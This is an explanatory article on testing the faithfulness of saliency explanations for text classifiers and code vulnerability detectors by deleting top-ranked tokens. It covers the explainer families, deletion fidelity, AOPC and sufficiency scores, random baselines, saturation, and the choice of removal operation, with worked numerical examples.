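# Testing saliency explanations of text and code classifiers by deleting the top-ranked tokens

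## Classifiers, saliency explanations and the question of faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Neural networks do this well, but people cannot read the reason for a particular decision from the network's parameters. A saliency explanation gives each piece of the input a score meant to reflect how much that piece contributed to the prediction, usually shown as a coloured highlight. The methods that compute these scores, called explainers, often disagree, so users need some way to decide which highlights to believe. One common test deletes the highest-scoring pieces and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. Researchers apply it to classifiers of ordinary text and to those that search source code for security flaws.

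### From tokens to a probability

The classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks in text, or names, operators and brackets in source code. *Double Trouble* (2021), a paper on explaining text classifiers, uses the one-line film review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." This review has eight tokens, counting the full stop. The network looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through layers that combine each token with its context. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the logits are 4 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive"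 is e^4 / (e^4 + e^−1), or 0.993.

With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and it changes little when that gap is already large. Shrinking the gap from 5 to 2 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.881, while shrinking it from 12 to 9 leaves the probability above 0.999. A very confident classifier can therefore lose much of its support for a class with almost no change in the probability. Researchers differ on whether to track the logit or the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explainers, takes the logit as the quantity to explain, whereas *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows either. The latter also holds the class fixed. If an edit makes the classifier label a positive review negative with probability 0.8, the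 relevant number is the 0.2 that remains for "positive".

Vulnerability detectors for code work the same way. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes seven that all turn a fragment of source code into a vector and compute the probability that the fragment contains a vulnerability. Some take a whole function, while others take a slice, meaning the statements that data or control flow connects to a risky operation. Some process the fragment as a sequence of tokens and others as a graph.

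VulDeePecker is a sequence-based vulnerability detector for C and C++, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) shows how it processes a seven-line slice of code. The code reserves one buffer for 50 wide characters and a second for 100, fills the second, and then calls `memmove(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t))`. This call copies 100 characters into the space for 50, causing a buffer overflow. Before the slice enters the network, the detector replaces names and constants with placeholders such as VAR0 and INT0 and cuts the sequence to 50 tokens. The published token listing has INT0 for both the 50 and the 100, and the cut removes most of the line that reserves the smaller buffer. The detector still flags the slice correctly, even though the size mismatch that causes the overflow is almost entirely missing from its input.

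### How explainers score tokens

Several explainers need access to the network's internals. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with small changes to a token's embedding, the numbers that represent it. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products, which gives the token a single signed score. Sarpong and Commey point out that a token can matter a great deal yet have a gradient near zero, because the network's response has flattened out at that point.

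Integrated gradients uses gradients from more than that one point. It starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information (often all zeros), and moves in small steps to the real input, averaging the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each number's average gradient by the change in that number. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the class scores at the real input and the baseline.

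Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contributions. It repeats this down to the input, keeping the total constant. DeepLift makes a similar backward pass, but divides the difference between the outputs for the real input and a reference input.

LIME needs only the ability to run the classifier. It makes many copies of the input with random tokens missing and records the prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses each token's coefficient as its score. Because the deletions are random, the top-ranked tokens can change between runs. In the 2019 security study, repeated runs of LIME on the same VulDeePecker inputs shared fewer than half of their top ten tokens on average.

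SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A token's score is the average change in the prediction when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time. An exact calculation requires a prediction for every subset of tokens: 256 for the eight-token review and more than a quadrillion for a 50-token slice. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does.

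Occlusion removes one token, runs the classifier again, and scores the token by how much the class score falls. It shows no difference between the seven words of the film review in *Double Trouble*, because the classifier still predicts "positive" with a confidence of 1.0 whichever word is removed.

Many networks compute attention weights as part of their normal operation. An attention layer builds each token's new representation as a weighted mixture of the others, and some researchers have presented those weights as saliency scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, cite a series of studies against this practice. They think attention weights probably fail as explanations because each position already holds a blend of the surrounding text by the time the weights apply to it. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*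 (2025) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, still answered questions well when almost every position in its later layers was set to zero except the full stops and question marks. When only those marks were set to zero, performance collapsed. Two other models showed the pattern much less clearly. A heavy weight on a full stop in such a layer may thus reflect the sentence before it and have little to do with the full stop itself.

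The families can produce quite different explanations. For the buffer overflow, integrated gradients highlights the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME highlights `memmove` and scores `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. Explanations can differ without any calculation error, as Sarpong and Commey illustrate with a model that multiplies two inputs, x and y, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to y. Each result is correct for its baseline, but a developer who wants to know what the detector relied on still has to choose between them.

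### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Shanklin and colleagues refer more cautiously to how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and argue that even this wording leaves choices open. They show that each of three established measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations in the opposite order from another measure.

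A shortcut based on punctuation illustrates the difference between the two properties. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) describes an experiment that added punctuation to training texts according to their labels, so that a classifier could learn the mark as a shortcut. If, for example, every positive review began with a comma and every negative one with a full stop, a classifier might learn to use only the opening mark. It would then label "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." as positive whenever a comma was placed in front of it. A faithful explanation would give the comma all the weight and "entertaining" none, and most people would conclude that the explainer was broken. An explanation that highlighted "Enormously entertaining" would look sensible but would be wrong about the model.

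The example is artificial, but milder versions occur. The security study found many highlighted semicolons, brackets and equality signs in VulDeePecker's explanations, and took this as a sign that the detector had overfitted, or learned peculiarities of its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), studied networks that first select some words and then classify from the selection alone. For one such network on film reviews, they correctly predicted 57.8% of its decisions using only the length of the selected text and its counts of capitals and characters such as commas and dashes, against 51.2% with the same counts from the full text. This modest correlation doesn't establish whether the network used those characters.

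A classifier can be right to rely on punctuation. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) gives the example "You are late! Hurry up!", where the exclamation marks convey some of the feeling. An odd-looking highlight is therefore weak evidence against either the explainer or the model.

Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing in it would lead the judge to doubt it.

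### Why researchers intervene on the input

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people to mark the words that justify a label and counting the overlap with the words the explanation highlights. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) does this for film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs, and measures faithfulness separately. DeYoung and colleagues also separate the two, because agreement with human markings does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare against.

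*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. After training on film reviews, these classifiers largely ignore the prose whenever the text contains a rating such as "7 / 10". A person who marks up the review will probably mark the prose, so an answer key made from such markings would penalise a faithful explanation, which highlights the rating. A developer who knew about the shortcut could look for it among the top tokens, but developers usually do not know about such shortcuts in advance.

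The same difficulty arises in code, even when the exact position of the flaw is known. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) shows a function that a token-based detector correctly flags, but the lines with the highest scores are unrelated to the faulty `sprintf` calls. Either the explainer misidentified the lines the detector relied on, or the detector relied on irrelevant code.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which an explainer highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights reflect what the classifier did.

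Statistics about the training data do not show what a model relies on either. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. To test whether a trained model uses such a pattern, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the trained model's probability shifted. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither of the two models they tested relied on it. Removing three other patterns shifted BERT's probability but barely affected RoBERTa, a closely related model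 trained on the same examples. Reliance on a pattern therefore has to be tested on each model, by changing the input and observing the output.

The deletion test applies this idea to an explanation. A set of highlights implies that the classifier relied on some tokens more than on others, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasing the supposedly important ones as a stress test of that claim. DeYoung and colleagues write that the model "ought to be less confident" afterwards. The test removes the tokens with the highest scores, runs the classifier again, and compares the probability of the original class before and after. Of two explainers, the one whose tokens produce the larger fall counts as more faithful. This comparison tacitly assumes that removing a token the model relies on lowers the probability, and that little else does.

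The test remains in wide use, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies it to large language models with LIME and Kernel SHAP. But both halves of the premise can fail. An edit seldom changes only one thing, and Ravuru and Srivastava concede that even their careful rewrites cannot hold every other property of the input fixed. A sentence with tokens deleted may also be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness to require both that the scores predict the effects of the edits and that the model's training covered edits of that kind.

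The film review shows how the other half can fail. Deleting "entertaining" leaves the reported confidence at 1.0, which is compatible with three explanations. The classifier may not use the word, it may use the word but have enough support from the remaining ones, or the logit may have fallen too little to show in the probability.

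## How the top-k deletion score is calculated

Deleting one token from one review gives an ambiguous result, so researchers usually delete several tokens at once, take the difference between the classifier's probability before and after the deletion, and average this difference over many inputs. They differ in how many tokens they delete, how they rank them and which probability they measure, so two papers can report very different numbers for the same explainer and classifier.

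### The procedure and the formula

The k tokens that the explainer scores highest for the predicted class form the top-k set. The researcher deletes them or puts something neutral in their place, and runs the classifier again. Subtracting the new probability of the original class from the old one gives the drop for that input, and averaging the drops gives the deletion fidelity:

`fidelity = (1/T) Σ [f(x_i) − f(x_i*)]`

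Here T is the number of inputs, `f(x_i)` is the probability for input i, and `x_i*` is the same input with its top-k set altered. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.60, the drop is 0.35. A negative drop means the classifier became more confident without those tokens. No drop can exceed the starting probability, so an input that starts at 0.70 can add at most 0.70 to the sum.

This quantity has several names. Cheng and colleagues call it fidelity in their tests of sequence-based vulnerability detectors, where f is the probability that the code is vulnerable. DeYoung and colleagues call it comprehensiveness, because it is meant to show whether the explanation included everything the model needed. If the explainer missed an important passage, that passage stays in the text and can keep the probability high. Sakib, Wang and colleagues call it FID-k in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale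 Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026). For sentiment classifiers, they mask the five tokens with the largest SHAP values in each text and average the fall in the probability of the predicted class.

### Three inputs worked through

Suppose a two-class classifier processes three inputs, and a researcher removes the top-ranked token from each and then the top three. The columns for k = 0, 1 and 3 give the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted.

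| Input | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | Drop at k = 1 | Drop at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.850 | 0.743 | 0.483 | 0.107 | 0.367 |

The deletion fidelity is 0.107 for k = 1 and 0.367 for k = 3. At k = 1, the rise of 0.05 in input C cancels the whole fall in input B and a little of the fall in input A. Without C, the mean would be 0.185. The median drop is only 0.02. The mean alone doesn't show that one of the three inputs moved the wrong way, or that almost all of the effect came from A. An explainer whose deletions lowered every probability by 0.107 would get the same score.

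The mean also combines inputs whose results need different explanations. B hardly changes even after three removals. The explainer may have picked unimportant tokens, or the remaining tokens may give the classifier enough evidence, as they may for the film review. In C, removing one token raises the probability and removing three lowers it. The top token may have counted against the predicted class, which would mean the explainer got its sign wrong. Or the token may have mattered only in combination with the other two, or the first edit may have produced an odd text that made the classifier respond unpredictably. A histogram of the drops, or just the share of negative ones, would at least show that such cases exist.

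### From flipped pixels to deleted words

The test comes from image classification. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, checked their explanations by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended this to colour photographs. They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by relevance and overwrote them with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After 100 squares, they had overwritten 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random colours.

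Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It averages the drop over all the steps from 0 to L, and then over all images:

`AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σ [f(x^(0)) − f(x^(k))]`, summed over k = 0 to L

In this formula, `x^(k)` is the image after k removals. An early fall in the classifier's output counts again at every later step, so AOPC is higher for rankings that put the most important regions first. Deletion fidelity at a single k does not depend on the order of tokens within the top-k set. Swapping the first- and third-ranked tokens of input A would leave deletion fidelity at k = 3 unchanged but would probably change AOPC.

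With the steps k = 0, 1 and 3, the three inputs above have an AOPC of (0 + 0.107 + 0.367) / 3, or 0.158. The zero comes from comparing each input with itself. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) leaves that term out and divides by the number of removals, L, which would give 0.237 for the same data. Leaving out the zero multiplies the score by (L+1)/L. This hardly matters for 100 steps, but it raises the score by a fifth for the five steps common in work on text.

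In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), Leila Arras and colleagues adapted the test to text. They deleted words one after another by setting their vectors to zero and tracked how often the classifier still got the topic right. They used 4,963 documents of at least 100 tokens and found that LRP identified important words better than a gradient-based explainer. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) repeats the procedure with three convolutional networks, and *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) applies it to a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions.

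*LEMNA* (2018) introduced an explainer for security classifiers and its own version of the deletion test, called the "feature deduction test". This test removes the highest-ranked features and records the positive classification rate, which is the share of edited inputs that keep their original label. Removing five features lowered this rate to 25% or less. A second test transplants the top features into an input of another class and checks whether the label changes to match the class they came from. For a detector of malicious PDF files, transplanting five features changed the label in 75% of cases.

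*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* uses "descriptive accuracy", which is the probability that remains after the removal, so lower values are better. For the three inputs, the average descriptive accuracy is 0.743 at k = 1 and 0.483 at k = 3. Subtracting these values from the starting mean of 0.850 gives the drops in the table. With the same classifier and inputs, descriptive accuracy and the drop rank explainers in the same order. For VulDeePecker, the area under the curve of remaining probabilities was 0.571 for LIME and 0.574 for integrated gradients. The two explainers scored almost the same on average, although they had identified different calls as revealing the buffer overflow.

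DeYoung and colleagues then included comprehensiveness in the ERASER benchmark, which spans seven datasets, and paired it with sufficiency. According to Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these two metrics remain the usual tests of faithfulness for highlighted text. The thesis also lists later refinements, such as a normalised AOPC for comparing models.

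### Sufficiency and decision flips

To measure sufficiency, the researcher keeps only the top-k tokens, removes everything else, and again subtracts the new probability from the original one. If a review scores 0.95 in full and 0.90 when only its three top words remain, the sufficiency is 0.05. Lower is better, because a small difference means the selected words were enough to support the prediction. The value can be negative. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, DeYoung and colleagues measured −0.079 for LIME, so the model was on average more confident with the selected tokens alone than with the full text.

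An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a review praises a film in two sentences, either of which is enough for the classifier to label the review positive. If an explainer highlights only one of them, its sufficiency score is excellent because that sentence supports the prediction by itself, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because the other sentence remains after the deletion.

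Definitions of sufficiency also vary. For detectors that process code as a graph, Cheng and colleagues subtract the sufficiency value from one and call the result "fidelity−", so that higher is better. Other papers use "sufficiency" for a test that removes the lowest-ranked tokens first and checks how little the probability falls. This test gives the same result as keeping the top k if it continues until only k tokens are left, but it is far more lenient if it stops earlier. For example, removing the two lowest-ranked tokens from an eight-token review leaves the classifier six tokens, whereas keeping the top two leaves it only two.

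Flip measures, such as the positive classification rate, record whether the decision changes and ignore the size of the drop. If the classifier changes its decision when the probability falls below 0.5, the rate for the three inputs is 100% at k = 1, even though A has lost more than a third of its probability. At k = 3 the rate is 33%, and A and C count equally, although A fell to 0.20 and C fell to 0.40.

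Another measure counts how many tokens must be deleted before the classifier's decision changes. DeYoung and colleagues attribute it to Serrano and Smith and note that it requires many more runs of the classifier than a single deletion. Siwek and colleagues call their version Flip@k and stop counting after k deletions. The decision may not have changed by then for some inputs, such as B. The researcher must either leave these inputs out or assign them an arbitrary value, and leaving them out makes an explainer that fails on them look better than it is.

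### Choices that change the number

The score depends most obviously on k, the number of tokens removed. With k fixed at 5, the test removes most of an eight-token review but less than 1% of a typical 774-token film review in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average number of tokens that people had marked as evidence. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that such markings are often unavailable and that scores can't be compared across datasets if k differs.

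The main alternative is to delete a percentage of the tokens. DeYoung and colleagues calculate AOPC by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the drops. This adapts to the length of the text, but it works poorly for short inputs. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another ERASER dataset, average 16 tokens. One percent of that is about a sixth of a token, so whether the first step removes anything depends on how the software rounds.

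Researchers also have to decide how to rank tokens with negative scores, which count against the predicted class. A signed ranking puts these tokens last. An absolute ranking, which Sakib et al. and Siwek et al. use, orders tokens by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. For example, a classifier might add up a contribution to the logit gap for each word: +3 for "wonderful", +0.5 for "but" and −2 for "slow". The text "slow but wonderful" then has a gap of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818 for "positive". Even if the explainer reports these contributions exactly, the deletion score depends on the ranking. With k = 2, the signed ranking removes "wonderful" and "but", leaving a gap of −2 and lowering the probability by 0.698. The absolute ranking removes "wonderful" and "slow", leaving a gap of 0.5 and lowering the probability by 0.195.

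An absolute ranking can also arise unnoticed from how an explainer combines numbers. Gradient methods produce one value for each number in a token's embedding, and Zaman and Belinkov compare two ways of turning these values into a single score. Averaging them preserves the sign, but taking the square root of the sum of their squares always gives a positive result, so a token that opposes the prediction can look just like one that supports it.

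The score also depends on which class's probability the test tracks. Samek and colleagues follow the class that the model predicts, so their test needs no correct labels. The early word-deletion experiments follow the correct class. Siwek and colleagues define f as the probability that an article is true news, whatever the classifier predicts. Suppose that removing the top tokens lowers f from 0.95 to 0.40 for a real article and raises it from 0.05 to 0.60 for a fake one. The predicted class loses 0.55 in both cases, so the mean drop is 0.55 if the test follows the predicted class. If the test follows "true news", the mean drop is zero, because the fall of 0.55 in one article cancels the rise of 0.55 in the other.

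Such cancellation may have affected the results of Siwek and colleagues. For one of their two networks, they report an average drop of 0.014 with integrated gradients but an AOPC of 0.441. These figures are hard to reconcile because AOPC is also an average of drops. Opposite changes cancelling out in the average drop but not in the AOPC would explain the difference, although the published formulas measure changes for the same class in both.

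Finally, the score depends on which inputs enter the average. Cheng and colleagues use only vulnerable code that the detector correctly flagged, because a developer has no use for the location of a flaw that the detector missed. If the prediction for input C had been wrong, a similar rule would exclude C and raise the three-input score from 0.107 to 0.185 at k = 1 and from 0.367 to 0.400 at k = 3. Arras and colleagues tested correct and incorrect predictions separately. For the incorrect ones, they computed word scores for the true class and deleted the lowest-scoring words first. These should be the words that misled the classifier, so with a good explainer the accuracy rises as they are deleted.

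### The random baseline

A drop of 0.1 means little unless we know how large the drop would be if the same number of tokens were deleted at random. Most of the studies above therefore include a random baseline. DeYoung and colleagues assign random scores to the tokens and average the results of ten runs, while Cheng and colleagues repeat the random choice five times for each sample. The comprehensiveness AOPC values below come from ERASER, which used the same type of BERT-based network for these five datasets.

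| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On FEVER, attention weights produced a drop of 0.037 and random scores produced 0.034, so attention did barely better than chance. This is only clear from comparing the two scores. On CoS-E, attention's drop was about twice as large, at 0.080, but still close to the random value of 0.072. LIME clearly exceeded the random baseline on all five datasets. The same comparison is useful for sufficiency, where lower is better. On e-SNLI, attention scored 0.583 and random selection 0.487, so the tokens with the most attention supported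 the prediction less well than randomly chosen tokens.

An explainer can also do worse than random deletion because the test requires information that its scores do not contain. In the 2017 sentiment experiment, this happened to the gradient-based explainer on sentences that the network had misclassified, where the task was to find words that counted against the true class. The explainer measures only how sensitive the output is to each word, not whether the word raises or lowers it. Its lowest scores went to stop words such as "the" and "of", and deleting these did little to correct the error. The result shows that the explainer could not identify opposing evidence, but does not establish whether it could identify supporting evidence.

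Samek and colleagues saw a similar reversal with photographs. With the same classifier, their gradient-based heatmaps did worse than a random order on one collection of images but initially did better on another. They attributed the difference to the classifier having been trained on images like those in the second collection. A comparison with the random baseline therefore holds for a particular combination of explainer, classifier and data.

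### Saturation

Even with these choices fixed, the same loss of evidence can lower the probability by very different amounts. With two classes, the softmax probability of the predicted class is 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g is the logit gap in its favour. This curve is steepest at g = 0. If removing the top tokens reduces the gap from 6 to 3, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045. If it reduces the gap from 1 to −2, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.119, a drop of 0.612. The gap shrinks by three logits in both cases, but the second input adds more than thirteen times as much to the average drop.

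Deletion fidelity therefore gives most weight to inputs on which the classifier was unsure, and this can determine which explainer scores higher. Suppose one input has a gap of 6 logits and another has a gap of 1. Deleting the tokens chosen by explainer P lowers the first gap by 3 logits and leaves the second unchanged, while deleting those chosen by explainer Q lowers only the second gap, by 1 logit. P has removed three times as much evidence as Q, but its mean drop in probability is only 0.022, compared with 0.116 for Q.

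Measuring the drop in logits would put P ahead, but logits have no upper limit, so a few extremely confident predictions can dominate the average. An edit that reduces the gap from 12 to 2 counts as a drop of ten logits, although the classifier still gives the same answer with a probability of 0.881. An edit that reverses the decision by moving the gap from 1 to −1 counts as a drop of only two.

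## What counts as removing a token

A neural network cannot process an input with gaps, so a researcher who removes tokens has to close each gap or fill it with something. Both options change more than the token itself. The method chosen, called the removal operation, can alter the score even when the classifier, the explainer and k stay the same.

### Removing one word from one sentence

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." BERT splits this sentence into ten tokens, and "great" is the eighth. The table shows what eight removal operations do to it.

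| Removal operation | Result for "great" | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's also, clearly, fun." | The text is one token shorter, and "fun" moves from ninth to eighth place |
| MASK symbol | "It's also, clearly, MASK fun." | The text contains a symbol that the classifier's own training texts lacked |
| UNK symbol | "It's also, clearly, UNK fun." | The text seems to contain a word outside the vocabulary |
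| PAD symbol | "It's also, clearly, PAD fun." | A symbol that normally fills the space after a short text appears in the middle |
| Whitespace | A blank between the comma and "fun" | Some tokenisers drop the extra space, others turn it into a token |
| Hiding from attention | The text stays the same, but no position can draw on "great" | The attention weights on the other tokens rise |
| Zero embedding | The numbers that represent "great" all become zero | The position remains, and other tokens can still draw on it |
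| Input marginalisation | Many versions, such as "clearly, good fun", with their predictions averaged | The result depends on a second model that proposes the words |

Deletion leaves a natural sentence here, but it can also leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not" is removed from "not great fun". The three symbols keep every other token in place, but each has another use. MASK marks the words that BERT had to predict during pre-training, its general training on large amounts of text. Kim and colleagues reject it because it never appears when a classifier is trained for its task. The same objection applies to PAD in the middle of a sentence.

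Kim and colleagues call replacement with PAD "zero erasure" because PAD is token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary. Elsewhere, "zero" usually means that the embedding is all zeros, which is a different edit.

Hiding a token from attention leaves the order and length of the text intact. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, chose this method for a generative language model because deletion would have shifted the remaining tokens and required tokenizing the text again. The method works only for networks that use attention, so it cannot be used to compare them with older architectures that lack it.

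### Averaging over likely replacements

Input marginalisation avoids special symbols by filling the gap with real words. A language model estimates how likely each word w in its vocabulary is at that position, given the rest of the sentence. The classifier then processes the sentence once with each word, and the researcher averages its predictions, weighted by those likelihoods:

`p(class | rest) = Σ p(class | w, rest) × p(w | rest)`

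Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the second comma of their sentence. The classifier's probability for "positive" is 0.979 with the comma and 0.890 with PAD in its place, so the comma seems to contribute 0.089. Of the real words that could replace it, "a" has a likelihood of 0.009 and gives a probability of 0.977, while "not" has a likelihood of only 0.002 and lowers the probability to 0.457. If all the other candidates left the probability at 0.979, the likelihood-weighted average would be 0.978, and the comma would contribute only 0.001.

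The sum also includes the original token, which limits the score of any predictable word. If the language model gives the original word a likelihood of 0.98, the average can fall at most 0.02 below the original probability, however strongly the classifier relies on that word. Input marginalisation therefore measures how far the classifier's probability falls when the word has to be predicted from its context.

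The scores also depend on the language model that proposes words. Kim and colleagues first used standard BERT and then a version trained further on film reviews. With the further-trained model, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and a full calculation for one position needs one run of the classifier for each. Ignoring candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001 reduced this to 791 runs on average and barely changed the scores. Removing two tokens together takes far more computation, because the full sum covers more than 900 million pairs. For a larger top-k set, researchers have to draw a few random samples.

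Kim and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens with words sampled from BERT and measured the area under the curve of remaining probabilities, where lower is better. Input marginalisation scored 0.497, against 0.517 for an explainer based on UNK and 0.528 for one based on PAD. But input marginalisation and the test both used replacement words from BERT, which may have favoured that explainer. Kim and colleagues also found that input marginalisation gave lower scores to words that people had labelled as neutral, averaging 0.053 against 0.175 for PAD. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people, but a classifier may well rely on neutral words.

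### How much the choice matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five removal operations without using an explainer. They trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews and on sentence pairs. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and checked how often the classifier still gave the right answer. Because all five operations removed the same number of tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the operations themselves.

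Hiding tokens from attention or replacing them with MASK preserved accuracy best. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with MASK. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with hiding. These gaps are large compared with many differences between explainers, so a ranking of explainers under one operation may not hold under another.

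Input marginalisation was often more than ten points behind the best operation, which is surprising for a method designed to produce natural text. The supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* suggests a partial explanation. For the other four operations, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each input and took the majority prediction, which is likely to be more accurate than a single prediction. They used only one set per input for marginalisation because it was more than ten times slower. The language model also has little context when 80% of the text is missing, and its replacements may change the meaning.

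One response to this uncertainty is to use several operations. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deleting the token, replacing it with MASK, and hiding it from attention. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one operation but can conceal disagreement between them.

Explainers such as LIME also remove tokens. If LIME deletes tokens but the test masks them, LIME measures the effect of one edit and is scored on the effect of another. Hase and colleagues avoided this mismatch by hiding tokens from attention in both LIME and the test.

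### Removing part of a token

All these operations treat the top-k tokens alike. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) gives the example of two explainers that both select "like" and "movie" as the top two tokens but score them differently. Deleting both words gives the two explainers the same result. Zhao and Aletras instead remove a random part of every token's embedding, in proportion to the token's score.

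Soft comprehensiveness sets each number in a token's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the token's score. If the embedding has 768 numbers, a token with a score of 0.9 loses about 691 of them, and a token with a score of 0.1 loses about 77. Soft sufficiency reverses the rule, so the token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 numbers. Both measures apply their rule to every token, so there is no k to choose.

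Zhao and Aletras then divide the drop in probability by the drop from setting the whole input to zero. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the original text, 0.65 after soft removal and 0.50 for the all-zero input. Soft comprehensiveness is then 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. Soft sufficiency is one minus the corresponding ratio, so higher is better for both.

To compare the soft and hard versions, they measured how often each gave a real explanation a better score than random token scores for the same input. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the hard version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but even 52.9% is close to a coin toss. Ties may have lowered all four figures, since the metrics set negative drops to zero and a tie does not count as a success.

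In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news article about the American softball team, hard removal barely separated integrated gradients from random scores, with values of 0.186 and 0.194. With soft removal, the values were 0.997 and 0.003. Zhao and Aletras explain this by noting that integrated gradients scored the tokens very evenly, which made any choice of top tokens somewhat arbitrary. But the wide gap under soft removal could also arise if it removed far more of the input with one set of scores than with the other.

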